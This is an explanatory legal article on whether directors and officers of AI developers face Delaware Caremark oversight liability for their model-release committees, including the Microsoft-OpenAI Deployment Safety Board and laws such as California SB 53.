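# Directors' oversight liability and the committees that decide AI model releases

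## What release committees and the duty of oversight are

Companies that develop AI models usually have an internal body review a new model before release. Its members look at test results, consider how people could misuse the model, and then approve the release, delay it or ask for more safeguards. Such a body is a release committee, whatever the company calls it.

Under Delaware law, a company's directors (the members of its board) and officers (its senior executives) owe it a duty of oversight, often called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. They must make a good faith effort to set up a system that reports central risks to them, and they must act on what it reports. Those who fail in bad faith can personally owe the company damages. An American corporation follows the corporate law of the state where it registers, and most of the largest ones register in Delaware. OpenAI and Anthropic,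 which make ChatGPT and Claude, are Delaware corporations. Microsoft is a Washington corporation, but Washington courts often look to Delaware decisions for guidance.

As of mid-2026, no Delaware court had decided whether oversight liability extends to the committees that decide on AI releases. Delaware attorneys writing in May and June of that year found no ruling on an AI oversight claim, so any answer has to draw on cases about aircraft, food, drugs, banking and data. It is settled that a committee has no legal existence apart from its company, so it owes no duty and cannot be sued for breaching one. The duty falls on individual directors and officers, each of whom owes it to a particular corporation. The rest has to be inferred, but a release committee probably matters in two ways. Some of its members may owe the duty themselves because they are directors or officers, and directors who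 do not sit on it may depend on it to warn them.

### Four kinds of release committee

Most release decisions never reach a board of directors, because there are too many for a board to review. Management committees handle them instead. These committees are made up of officers or employees and report to executives or to the board. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft staff carried out pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). They also handled more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", the company's term for AI that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights.

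OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a management committee that advises executives, who make the decisions. Its members come from different parts of the company and assess risk levels, thresholds and safeguards before making recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, issued ahead of the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The group works alongside the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, meaning its published rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and approvals. Under the version then in force, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing one only at "high" or lower.

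Microsoft also leaves the final decision on its own most advanced models to executives. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff send the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, a model's risk scores before and after safeguards, with a recommendation. The recommendation must argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's added benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. The officers must also judge whether staff prepared the scores and recommendation "in a good faith attempt to determine the ultimate capabilities of the model". This requirement concerns the quality of testing, while a court deciding an oversight claim would ask whether the officers themselves acted in good faith. Still, an officer who approved a recommendation without looking at how staff had tested the model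 would have trouble explaining to a judge how they had met the requirement.

A board committee consists of a corporation's directors and holds power that the full board has delegated to it. OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with authority to oversee and delay major model releases. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of the training method reinforcement learning from human feedback, was due to join it after OpenAI named him a director in September 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese article on the appointment, reports that the committee has the final decision on new OpenAI models.

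Unusually, the committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, while a separate for-profit company builds and sells the models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee's only duty is to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. It also says OpenAI conceded that the for-profit's directors would consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

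Christiano's appointment also shows why it matters who sits on such a committee. On joining, he wrote that fast-growing AI capabilities carried a substantial risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, possibly very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Oversight liability depends heavily on what directors knew, and a board whose own member had written this would struggle to claim it was unaware of the danger. This is an inference, and directors would not learn from a general warning about AI that a particular model is unsafe or that the company is breaking a law.

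Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a release committee only in a loose sense. The trust is outside the company, and its trustees elect directors to Anthropic's board, so it influences releases mainly through the people it chooses. The trustees are not Anthropic directors, and no Delaware decision on oversight deals with a body quite like theirs.

A joint release board has members from two or more companies. The leading example is the Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board. It is also the hardest example to fit into oversight law, which assumes that one board oversees one company.

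### The Deployment Safety Board, then and now

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and sells products that run on OpenAI's models. Microsoft (2023) explained in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit that the two companies established the joint board's processes in 2021, before any regulation required a review. They agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability above which the joint board reviewed a model before its first release or before a "downstream deployment", meaning its later use in a product or service. The review included "capability discovery", or finding out what the model could do.

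Staff prepared detailed files for each review, recording how Microsoft and OpenAI had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including through adversarial testing and outside evaluations where staff thought them appropriate. The teams drew on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook, and on OpenAI's experience of building and deploying models. GPT-4 was one of several models that went through this process. After approval, Microsoft also reviewed GPT-4 within each product that used it, where it could add safeguards and measure their effect.

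Microsoft's description leaves out who sat on the joint board, how it voted, whether it could block a release outright, and whether the directors of either company ever saw its findings. Disputes have since arisen over whether some models skipped the board's review, including one released in India and one that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described in testimony.

It is not clear that the joint board still exists. Microsoft wrote about it in October 2023, but its later accounts of how it releases AI do not mention it. A passage on the collaboration with OpenAI in Microsoft's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* names three foundations for safe deployment: OpenAI's alignment research, OpenAI's preparedness framework and Microsoft's own standard. The release section of the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* covers more than 1,300 generative AI cases that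 Microsoft's own experts reviewed in 2024, and does not mention a joint review.

The companies then rewrote their partnership, and OpenAI (2025) announced the new agreement on 28 October 2025. It was part of a reorganisation that turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Under the agreement, Microsoft holds roughly 27 percent of that company, has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and may pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with others. If OpenAI declares that it has reached artificial general intelligence, an independent panel of experts will verify the claim. The announcement contains nothing about the Deployment Safety Board. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement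 that the October terms still stood.

OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement two months later. Under the version OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026, Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. That version does not mention the joint board either.

These announcements are summaries, and the contracts themselves may have a clause on joint review. The board's absence from the Frontier Governance Framework is also weak evidence that it has ended, because the framework mainly governs models that Microsoft develops itself. The public record does not show whether the joint board lapsed, each company absorbed its work, or it continues unannounced. The commercial case for it has probably weakened, since a release check that only Microsoft and OpenAI control makes less sense once OpenAI's models also reach customers through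 Microsoft's rivals. But Microsoft still has good reason to examine the models somehow, because OpenAI's products ship first on its cloud unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them, and it keeps its licence until 2032.

Microsoft told a government that certain releases required a joint review first. If that review has stopped and nothing has replaced it, the directors of either company may be relying on a safeguard that no longer exists. Whether that would breach the duty of oversight depends on what they knew.

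### Directors, officers and what they owe

A corporation is a legal person separate from the stockholders who own its shares. Stockholders elect the directors, who together, as a board, hold the power to direct the company's affairs. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, and leaves daily management to them. Directors and officers are fiduciaries because they look after property that is not theirs, and they must put the interests of those they serve ahead of their own.

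Delaware divides this fiduciary duty into care and loyalty. The duty of care requires directors and officers to inform themselves properly before making a decision, and a court will find a breach only if they were grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own. A Delaware company may state in its charter that its directors will pay no damages for breaches of care, and many do, but a charter cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith.

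The business judgment rule also protects directors. Courts presume that directors who made a decision informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Unless a plaintiff overcomes that presumption, the judge will not ask whether the decision was wise. Suppose a board studies a model's test results, hears the safety team's objections and votes for release anyway, and the model then does serious harm. If the directors were not knowingly breaking the law and had no personal stake in the outcome, the rule very likely protects them, even if most people in their position would have voted against release.

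The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, whereas oversight claims allege that directors failed to act, either because they never found out about a danger or because they found out and did nothing. A single AI release could involve both a decision and an omission, because the committee's approval is a decision and the board's failure to monitor the committee is an omission. Plaintiffs would emphasize the omission and defendants the decision. Delaware courts have not yet resolved this question for an AI release.

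An oversight claim belongs to the company because its fiduciaries have failed the company. Boards seldom sue their own members, so Delaware lets a stockholder sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. Someone injured by an AI model cannot bring an oversight claim as a victim, though she may have other claims against the developer. If she owned stock in the developer, she could sue as a stockholder, but she would not receive the damages.

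### Three cases that made the duty

In Graham v. Allis-Chalmers (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors could trust their subordinates until something gave them cause for suspicion, and that until then they had no duty to set up a "corporate system of espionage". Stockholders had sued the directors of Allis-Chalmers, a maker of heavy electrical equipment, after the company and four of its employees pleaded guilty to federal price-fixing charges. The company had more than 30,000 employees, and nothing showed that any director had known of the scheme. The stockholders argued that the directors should have known, partly because the government had obtained orders against the company over pricing in 1937. Under the court's rule, an AI company's directors would not have to ask about safety until something gave them cause to suspect a problem.

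Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, took a different view in 1996. Caremark, a health care company, had pleaded guilty to mail fraud after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Stockholders sued the directors, and the two sides agreed to settle, mostly for changes in how the company supervised itself. To decide whether the settlement was fair, Allen had to estimate what the claims were worth, which meant working out what the directors' duty was.

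Allen read Graham narrowly. He thought it let directors assume their employees are honest when they have no reason to doubt it, but did not excuse a board from making sure that information could reach it. Boards cannot do their job without timely and accurate reports. Federal sentencing rules had also begun to reward companies with programmes for catching violations, which a sensible board could not ignore. Directors therefore had to try in good faith to make sure the company had an adequate information and reporting system, and only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would show bad faith. Allen thought the case against Caremark's directors was weak, approved the settlement, and called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Because he held nobody liable, his account of the duty was not yet binding law.

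In Stone v. Ritter (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions, some of them connected to a fraud that two men had run through accounts at the bank. The court set out two ways directors can breach the duty of oversight. They can utterly fail to put any reporting system or controls in place, or they can have a system and consciously fail to monitor it, so that they don't learn of problems that need their attention. Either way, the plaintiff has to show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The court treated such a failure as a breach of loyalty, even if the directors gained nothing by it, so a charter cannot excuse it.

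The standard is hard for stockholders to meet because they must show bad faith. Directors do not breach the duty by carelessly setting up a poor reporting system, or by missing a warning because they were slow or disorganised. A terrible outcome does not prove bad faith either. Stockholders rarely got past the first stage of these cases until the Marchand decision of 2019, about contaminated ice cream, and the Boeing litigation that followed two crashes of the 737 MAX. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers.

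AmSouth's directors won because the stockholders could not show that the board had ignored the problem. An outside consultant's report described a working compliance programme, with a responsible officer, a department, annual training and a management committee that oversaw how the bank handled suspicious activity. The board had approved the policies, delegated the work and relied on regular reports. The court treated the committee as part of a good faith system even though the system had failed. By analogy, a committee of engineers and executives could be part of such a system at an AI company, as long as what it learns reaches the directors.

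## Who on a release committee owes the duty, and to which company

To work out who on a release committee could face an oversight claim, a lawyer has to establish which corporation each member serves, and whether as a director, an officer, an ordinary employee or an outside adviser. If a member serves two corporations, the lawyer has to establish their role in each.

### Directors

It is settled that a director owes the duty to the corporation whose board they sit on, and that the duty covers the whole company, including models the director never reviewed. Directors who also sit on a release committee do not owe a heavier duty, but they learn more. Since liability depends on what a person knew, they are probably easier to sue than colleagues who saw only a summary.

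The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, so in that role they owe the duty to the foundation. The foundation is a Delaware nonprofit with no stockholders to bring derivative suits, so enforcement falls mainly to the state's attorney general. Most of the foundation's directors also joined the for-profit company's board in the 2025 reorganisation, and they owe that company the duty separately. A committee member who sits only on the foundation's board does not owe the for-profit a director's duty, even though the committee rules on the for-profit's models.

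### Officers and the McDonald's ruling

Delaware companies choose their own officers' titles and duties, in their bylaws or by a board resolution. A "head of safety" might be an officer at one developer and an ordinary employee at another, so a lawyer should check the bylaws before relying on the title.

The authority for holding officers to the duty is a single case, *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). McDonald's stockholders sued David Fairhurst, who ran the company's human resources worldwide from 2015 to 2019, alleging that he had harassed employees and ignored signs of harassment throughout the company. Fairhurst argued that only directors owe a duty of oversight. No Delaware court had expressly applied the duty to officers before, but Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster rejected his argument.

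Laster started from Chancellor Allen's point in Caremark that a board needs timely information. Boards get most of it from officers, who run the company every day while directors meet a few times a year, so he reasoned that officers must have a duty to gather it. He also relied on Gantler v. Stephens (2009), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. Officers are agents of the company too, and an agent has to pass on facts the principal would want. Finally, he thought a board must be able to hold its officers to account, and wrote that no board would keep an officer who said that reporting problems was not part of the job.

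The officer's duty is narrower than the director's. A chief financial officer must make a good faith effort to set up reporting on finance, and a chief legal officer must do so on legal matters, but the head of sales is responsible for neither. Officers generally have to act on red flags only in their own areas. But Laster wrote that any officer might have to report a sufficiently prominent red flag, and that an officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss it as "not in my area". As with directors, a plaintiff has to prove bad faith. Laster considered requiring only gross negligence for officers, who are full-time and better paid than directors, but rejected it.

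We can only infer how a court would apply this to a release committee. Suppose the members are a safety chief, a general counsel and a head of product, all officers. The safety chief clearly has to act on a warning that the model failed a dangerous-capability test. The head of product could argue that testing is someone else's area. That argument looks weak if the company put them on the committee to decide whether test results justify a release, because a board can tailor an officer's responsibilities and a seat on the committee arguably does so. The argument would be weaker still if the warning was that the release would break a statute.

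The facts of Tower Air, a 2005 federal appeals case that Laster discussed, are closer to AI safety. An airline's director of safety told its officers about faulty aircraft maintenance and missing repair records, and the officers allegedly did nothing. The judges let the claim go ahead because bad faith seemed the only explanation for doing nothing when "lives are on the line". They were less sure that failing to tell the directors would have been enough by itself. A release committee that ignored its own safety team would resemble those officers. However, the case was about known faults in aircraft already flying, and a model's dangers are usually harder to establish before release.

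### What happened to the McDonald's claims

No officer paid damages as a result of the officer ruling. Five weeks later, in *Opinion Dismissing Claims Against Director Defendants* (2023), Laster dismissed the claims against the nine directors. He accepted that they had known of a problem. Workers had filed a wave of harassment complaints with a federal agency and gone on strike in ten cities, a senator had written to the company, and the directors had learned that Fairhurst had himself harassed an employee. But during 2019 the directors had worked with managers to hire consultants, rewrite policies and bring in new training. Laster could not infer bad faith from that record, and he noted that even a grossly negligent response would not have made them liable.

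That decision also ended the case against Fairhurst. The stockholders had not asked the board to sue him, so to proceed they had to show demand futility, meaning that the board could not have judged the lawsuit impartially. They had argued that the directors themselves risked liability in the same affair. That argument failed once the claims against the directors were dismissed, as Laster explained in *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023).

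The Court of Chancery recognizes that an officer on a release committee owes the duty, but stockholders will seldom manage to enforce it when the board itself is not at fault. The board can enforce it at any time, and so can a trustee if the company goes bankrupt. The Delaware Supreme Court has not ruled on whether officers owe the duty, and in 2026 Matera still wrote in *Algorithmic Oversight* that extending it to them "remains debated". The Supreme Court would probably confirm the extension, because it follows directly from Gantler.

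### Employees and outside experts

Most members of a management committee are probably engineers, lawyers and policy staff who are not officers. They are still the company's agents, so they owe it loyalty and must make a reasonable effort to tell it what it would want to know. An engineer who hid a failed test could in theory owe her employer damages, but she would be far more likely to lose her job. McDonald's does not extend the duty of oversight to employees below officer rank, and a court would have to make new law to do so.

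Outside experts owe the company what they promised in their contracts. A professor who advises a committee does not become a fiduciary by attending its meetings, though someone who acts for the company and under its control may count as an agent. Experts matter more for the protection directors can get by relying on their advice.

### What a board can delegate, and when it can rely on others

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board may form committees and give them almost all of its power, apart from a few matters such as amending the bylaws. Every member of such a committee must be a director, so a release committee that includes a non-director, such as a senior engineer, cannot be a board committee. The board may still leave release decisions to a management committee, because the statute allows others to manage the company "under the direction of" the board. The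 board can take that authority back.

A joint release board with members from two companies cannot be a board committee of either, but a company can agree by contract to wait for the joint board's approval. Since 2024, Delaware has expressly allowed a corporation to promise a stockholder that it will not take a given step without the consent of named "persons or bodies". Microsoft is a stockholder in OpenAI, so such a promise could bind OpenAI to the joint board's decision. OpenAI's directors would still owe their fiduciary duties, because the legislature allowed these contracts without changing those duties.

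Section 141(e) fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the corporation's officers, employees or board committees. It also covers reports from anyone else whom the director reasonably believes to be an expert on the matter and who was selected with reasonable care "by or on behalf of the corporation". Nobody has tested this protection for a joint release board, but the wording suggests two problems.

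If engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, sat on a joint board and told OpenAI's directors that a model was safe, the directors would have to treat them as outside experts because they would not be OpenAI's employees. Since Microsoft would have chosen the engineers, OpenAI's directors might struggle to show that anyone had selected them with care on OpenAI's behalf. The directors could fix this with little effort by having their own staff check the engineers' qualifications, or by having OpenAI's members of the joint board present its findings.

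Protection also depends on a report. Section 141(e) covers information "presented to the corporation", so directors who never received the joint board's findings would have nothing to rely on. They could say they reasonably believed a reporting system existed, and that might be a good defence. Laster gave the example of a board that tells an officer to set up a reporting system and reasonably believes the officer has done so. If the officer has not, the officer may be liable, but the directors are not unless they failed in bad faith to follow up. If a release committee sent no reports, directors could use that defence for a while, but after several major launches they would find it harder to explain why nobody had asked for one.

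Matera argues that directors' reliance has to be informed and that they should reassess it from time to time. He is writing about boards that use AI tools to monitor compliance, but the same applies to a board that leaves safety to a committee, and especially to reliance on the Deployment Safety Board. Directors who approved that arrangement in 2021 may have had good reason to trust it then, but they needed to reassess it after the companies had rewritten their partnership twice.

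### Members who serve two companies

Each member of a joint release board normally owes duties only to their own employer. A Microsoft vice-president who votes to approve an OpenAI model acts as Microsoft's officer. If the model turns out to be dangerous, OpenAI's stockholders cannot sue the vice-president for failing to oversee OpenAI, because the vice-president had no duty to oversee that company.

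Some people hold office in two companies. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until he left OpenAI's in March 2023, although nothing public suggests that he sat on the joint release board. The leading Delaware case on directors in this position is Weinberger v. UOP (1983). Signal, a conglomerate, owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who served on both boards used UOP's information to study the price, and concluded that anything up to $24 a share would be a good investment for Signal. UOP's independent directors never saw the study, and the deal went through at $21. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a person who sits on both boards owes each company the same undiluted loyalty. Such directors must act for the good of both companies unless they stay out of the matter completely or independent people negotiate for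 each side.

A release decision could set two companies' interests against each other. Microsoft might want a model quickly for a product launch while OpenAI would be better off waiting for more tests, or the other way round. Someone with duties to both could abstain from the vote. That deals with the conflict of interest but probably not with oversight, because the person still knows what the committee learned. Agency law does not require an agent to pass on facts if doing so would break a superior duty to somebody else, so a member who learned of a danger in confidence from one company might be unable to warn the other. The simplest solution is for companies not to appoint anyone who holds office at both to a joint board.

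A stockholder who brings a derivative suit must own stock in the company whose claim it is. Delaware sometimes lets a parent's stockholders sue on behalf of a company that the parent controls, but Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI falls well short of ordinary control. Microsoft could sue OpenAI's directors itself, as a stockholder. Microsoft's directors would decide whether to sue, which would be awkward if their own staff had approved the same release.

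A claim for aiding and abetting is a more realistic way to reach the other company. Anyone who knowingly takes part in a director's breach of duty can be liable for it, whichever company they work for. If OpenAI's directors deliberately ignored a red flag and Microsoft's members of the joint board knew it and helped them, OpenAI would have a claim against Microsoft. The standard is strict. In a 2024 case about the software company Mindbody, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a buyer who knew of the seller's breach and kept quiet had not taken part in it, so a partner who only attended the meeting would probably not be liable.

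### Two arguments for a wider reach

Plaintiffs could first argue that the partner company owes duties of its own because a joint release board is a joint venture, and joint venturers are fiduciaries for one another. Delaware courts look for a common purpose, joint control, shared ownership of the venture's subject matter, a share in the profits and a duty to share the losses. A joint release board has a common purpose and perhaps joint control, but it has no profits or losses, and OpenAI owns the models the board reviews. Plaintiffs would do better to argue that the whole Microsoft-OpenAI partnership is the venture, since it involves shared revenue and licensed technology, but sharing revenue is different from sharing profits and losses.

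Even if a court accepted the argument, it would do little to support oversight claims. The two companies would owe duties to each other and could sue each other, but the directors of one would still not owe a Caremark duty to the other's stockholders. Delaware courts have sometimes held the people who run a corporate partner personally responsible to the partnership, beginning with a 1991 case about the restaurant business USACafes. But they have mostly limited that doctrine to people who used the partnership's property to enrich themselves.

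The second argument is that a partner who can veto releases controls the developer and therefore owes the fiduciary duties of a controlling stockholder. This argument once had some support. In Kahn v. Lynch (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court treated a company with 43.3 percent of the stock as a controller because it dominated the board's decisions. In a 2018 case about the software company Basho, the Court of Chancery held that an investor had taken effective control by using its contractual vetoes to cut off every other source of funding.

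Delaware's legislature made the argument much harder in March 2025. Under the amended section 144, a person is a controlling stockholder only if they meet one of three tests:

1. They own or control a majority of the voting power in the election of directors.
2. They have the right to choose a majority of the board.
3. They hold at least a third of that voting power, together with power to manage the company that makes them the practical equal of a majority holder.

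Contractual vetoes count only towards the third test, and only for someone who already has at least one-third of the votes. Microsoft has about 27 percent, so it does not meet that test. The OpenAI Foundation is the controller because it, rather than Microsoft, chooses OpenAI's directors. The statute also recognises a "control group" of people who act together, but existing controllers cannot be members, so Microsoft could not form one with the foundation.

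In a unanimous decision in Rutledge v. Clearway Energy on 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected stockholders' claim that the amendments were unconstitutional. The court also upheld their application to past events, according to WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). Fox Rothschild's *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court* describes the new test as replacing the courts' fact-intensive one.

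Plaintiffs could still argue that the older cases decide who is a controller in an oversight claim. Section 144's definition applies "for purposes of this section", and the section is about transactions in which directors or controllers have a conflict of interest, which an oversight claim does not have to involve. A court might agree, but the plaintiff would then have to show that a controller has a duty to monitor the company. Judges have usually described the controller's duty as a duty not to use its power to harm the company, and a partner that failed to use a veto has not used its power at all. The 2025 law also bars damages against controllers for carelessness alone. Both arguments therefore look weak against Microsoft, and the joint venture argument is only slightly stronger.

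### Which state's law applies

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties, wherever a stockholder sues. One approval by a joint release board could therefore lead to an oversight claim under Delaware law for OpenAI and another under Washington law for Microsoft.

Washington's corporation statute requires directors, and officers with discretionary authority, to act in good faith, with ordinary prudence and in what they reasonably believe to be the company's best interests. The Washington Supreme Court followed Delaware on demand futility in a 2009 case about F5 Networks. Federal judges applying Washington law have also used the Caremark standard, so Microsoft's directors should assume that it binds them. It is unclear whether Washington would also follow the Delaware McDonald's decision and extend the oversight duty to officers. This matters more for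 Microsoft than for most companies because its executives have the final say on its most advanced models.

Nevada protects directors and officers more than Delaware does. xAI, which makes the Grok models, incorporated in Nevada in 2023. The state's statute makes a director or officer personally liable only for a breach that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. In Chur v. Eighth Judicial District Court (2020), the Nevada Supreme Court added that a plaintiff must show that the person knew the conduct was wrongful. This standard overlaps heavily with Delaware's idea of bad faith, but it is harder for plaintiffs to meet. A Delaware judge can infer bad faith if a board never tried to set up any reporting on a central risk, whereas directors of a Nevada company could answer that they did not know their inaction was wrong.

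SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026, has been a Texas corporation since 2024. Texas changed its law in 2025 so that, in companies that list their shares in the United States or opt in, a plaintiff has to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. Listed companies, and companies that opt in and have enough shareholders, can also require stockholders to own a minimum stake of up to 3 percent of the shares before bringing a derivative suit. Texas courts have said little about oversight, and few stockholders in a very large company will own enough shares to meet a 3 percent minimum and bring a case that could clarify the law.

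### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic, like OpenAI's for-profit company, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' interests with the public benefit named in its charter, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity in the long term. A board could therefore delay a profitable model for safety without having to show that the delay would pay off for stockholders.

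That permission helps directors more than the obligation to balance helps anyone else. The statute gives the public no right to sue, and directors owe no duty to people merely because a model might hurt them. A court must accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal stake in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over a failure to balance. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it reorganised in 2025, so its stockholders would have needed about $10 billion of stock to sue. For listed companies the threshold is the lower of 2 percent and $2 million of stock, which a pension fund could easily meet.

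The 2 percent rule covers only suits about balancing, so smaller stockholders should still be able to bring an ordinary oversight claim. They might argue that a company founded to develop AI safely chose to make safety a central risk, and that its directors knew this from the charter. The charter is some evidence of what the directors knew. But unless the charter provides otherwise, Delaware does not treat a failure to balance as bad faith when deciding whether a charter can excuse directors from damages. A stockholder would still have to prove that the directors knowingly neglected the duty that directors of any Delaware corporation owe.

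## Which AI harms the duty covers

Directors and officers of an AI company breach the duty of oversight if they knowingly let the company break the law. It is much less certain that they breach it by letting the company lawfully release a dangerous model. Delaware judges draw a settled distinction between legal risk (that a company breaks a statute, regulation or order) and business risk (that a lawful activity turns out badly). How it applies to AI has to be inferred, and has changed since 2025 because legislators have turned some of the safety promises that developers made voluntarily into legal obligations.

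### Legal risk and business risk

Citigroup lost billions on securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Its stockholders sued the directors for failing to monitor the danger, and cited press reports, economists' warnings and the collapse of several mortgage lenders as red flags. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims in 2009. The warnings showed that the market was getting worse, but none suggested that anyone at Citigroup was breaking the law. Chandler wrote that a Caremark-type duty to monitor business risk would be "fundamentally different" from the existing duty. Companies make money by taking risks, and a judge who knows that a risk turned out badly cannot reliably tell whether the directors were foolish to take it.

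The SolarWinds case, Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle (2022), applied this reasoning to crimes by outsiders. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had slipped malicious code into an update of SolarWinds' network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Stockholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the roughly two years between the company's stock market listing and the attack. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock thought the reporting was poor but saw no bad faith, since the board had assigned the subject to two committees and one of them had received a briefing. He also found that no law required SolarWinds to defend its systems in a particular way. The stockholders had cited guidance from the securities regulator and the stock exchange, but it did not create such an obligation. Without one, he reasoned, deciding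 how much to spend on keeping criminals out is an ordinary business judgment.

Glasscock noted that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, but he could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which directors acted in such bad faith that they would be liable. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision in 2023, so the possibility remains open, though no plaintiff has yet won on that theory.

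Massey Energy was a coal company whose Upper Big Branch mine exploded in 2010, killing 29 miners. Stockholders alleged that its chief executive, Don Blankenship, had knowingly flouted safety law to cut costs and that the board had gone along with him. In 2011 Leo Strine, then a vice chancellor, thought their claim was worth pursuing, because a fiduciary cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly causing it to seek profit by breaking the law, even if the fines would cost less than compliance. The claim never reached judgment, because Strine declined to block the sale of the company and the stockholders then lost the right to sue on its behalf.

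Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn's 2026 decision in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* shows how hard it is to fit a case into the *Massey* pattern. After a door plug blew off a Boeing jet in flight in January 2024, stockholders argued that the directors had put profit ahead of the law by approving production targets that the factories could not safely meet. Zurn dismissed the claim. The stockholders had not asserted that the targets broke any law, and she treated monthly production goals as business decisions. By analogy, a board that sets an ambitious schedule for releasing AI models is making a business decision, unless it knows that meeting the schedule means breaking a rule.

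### Laws that turn safety promises into legal risks

Developers' safety frameworks were voluntary at first, so a company that skipped a test it had promised to run might have misled its customers, but it broke no rule about testing.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model. The company can therefore become legally bound to follow its release committee's own procedure.

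Suppose a framework requires a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a release committee approves a model without that test. Before 2026 the company would only have broken a promise, but the omission now violates a statute, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A director who learns of the omission and knowingly lets the release go ahead is letting the company break the law, as Massey's directors allegedly did. That a court would draw this comparison is an inference, but it follows closely from settled principles.

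Drug regulation provides a precedent. In 2019 the Court of Chancery let an oversight claim proceed against the directors of Clovis Oncology because they had allegedly ignored signs that the company was breaching its protocol for a cancer drug trial. The protocol set out how to count patients who had responded to the drug, and federal rules bound the company to it, but managers allegedly reported better results than it allowed. An AI safety framework under SB 53 is similar in that the company drafts the rules and a statute makes them binding. The analogy is weaker in that regulators examine a drug trial closely before approving the drug, whereas California does not approve AI models or frameworks.

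SB 53 also narrows the protection that the SolarWinds decision gives directors. Large developers' frameworks must cover how they protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that store what a model has learned) from theft. A board that knew the company was ignoring its published security rules could no longer describe a theft as a pure business risk, even if outsiders committed it.

In its last round of amendments, the California Legislature weakened the statute. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and exempted misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. *California SB 53* (2025) also includes a finding that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". The finding creates no general duty to take care, so a stockholder could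 not treat carelessness alone as a breach of the statute.

These are the main AI laws that could create legal risk for a developer, as they stood in early December 2026:

| Law | In force | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
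| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register; publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | For the most capable models: test them, reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
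| California SB 243, companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI where users could be misled; keep and publish a suicide-prevention protocol | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, payable to an injured user |
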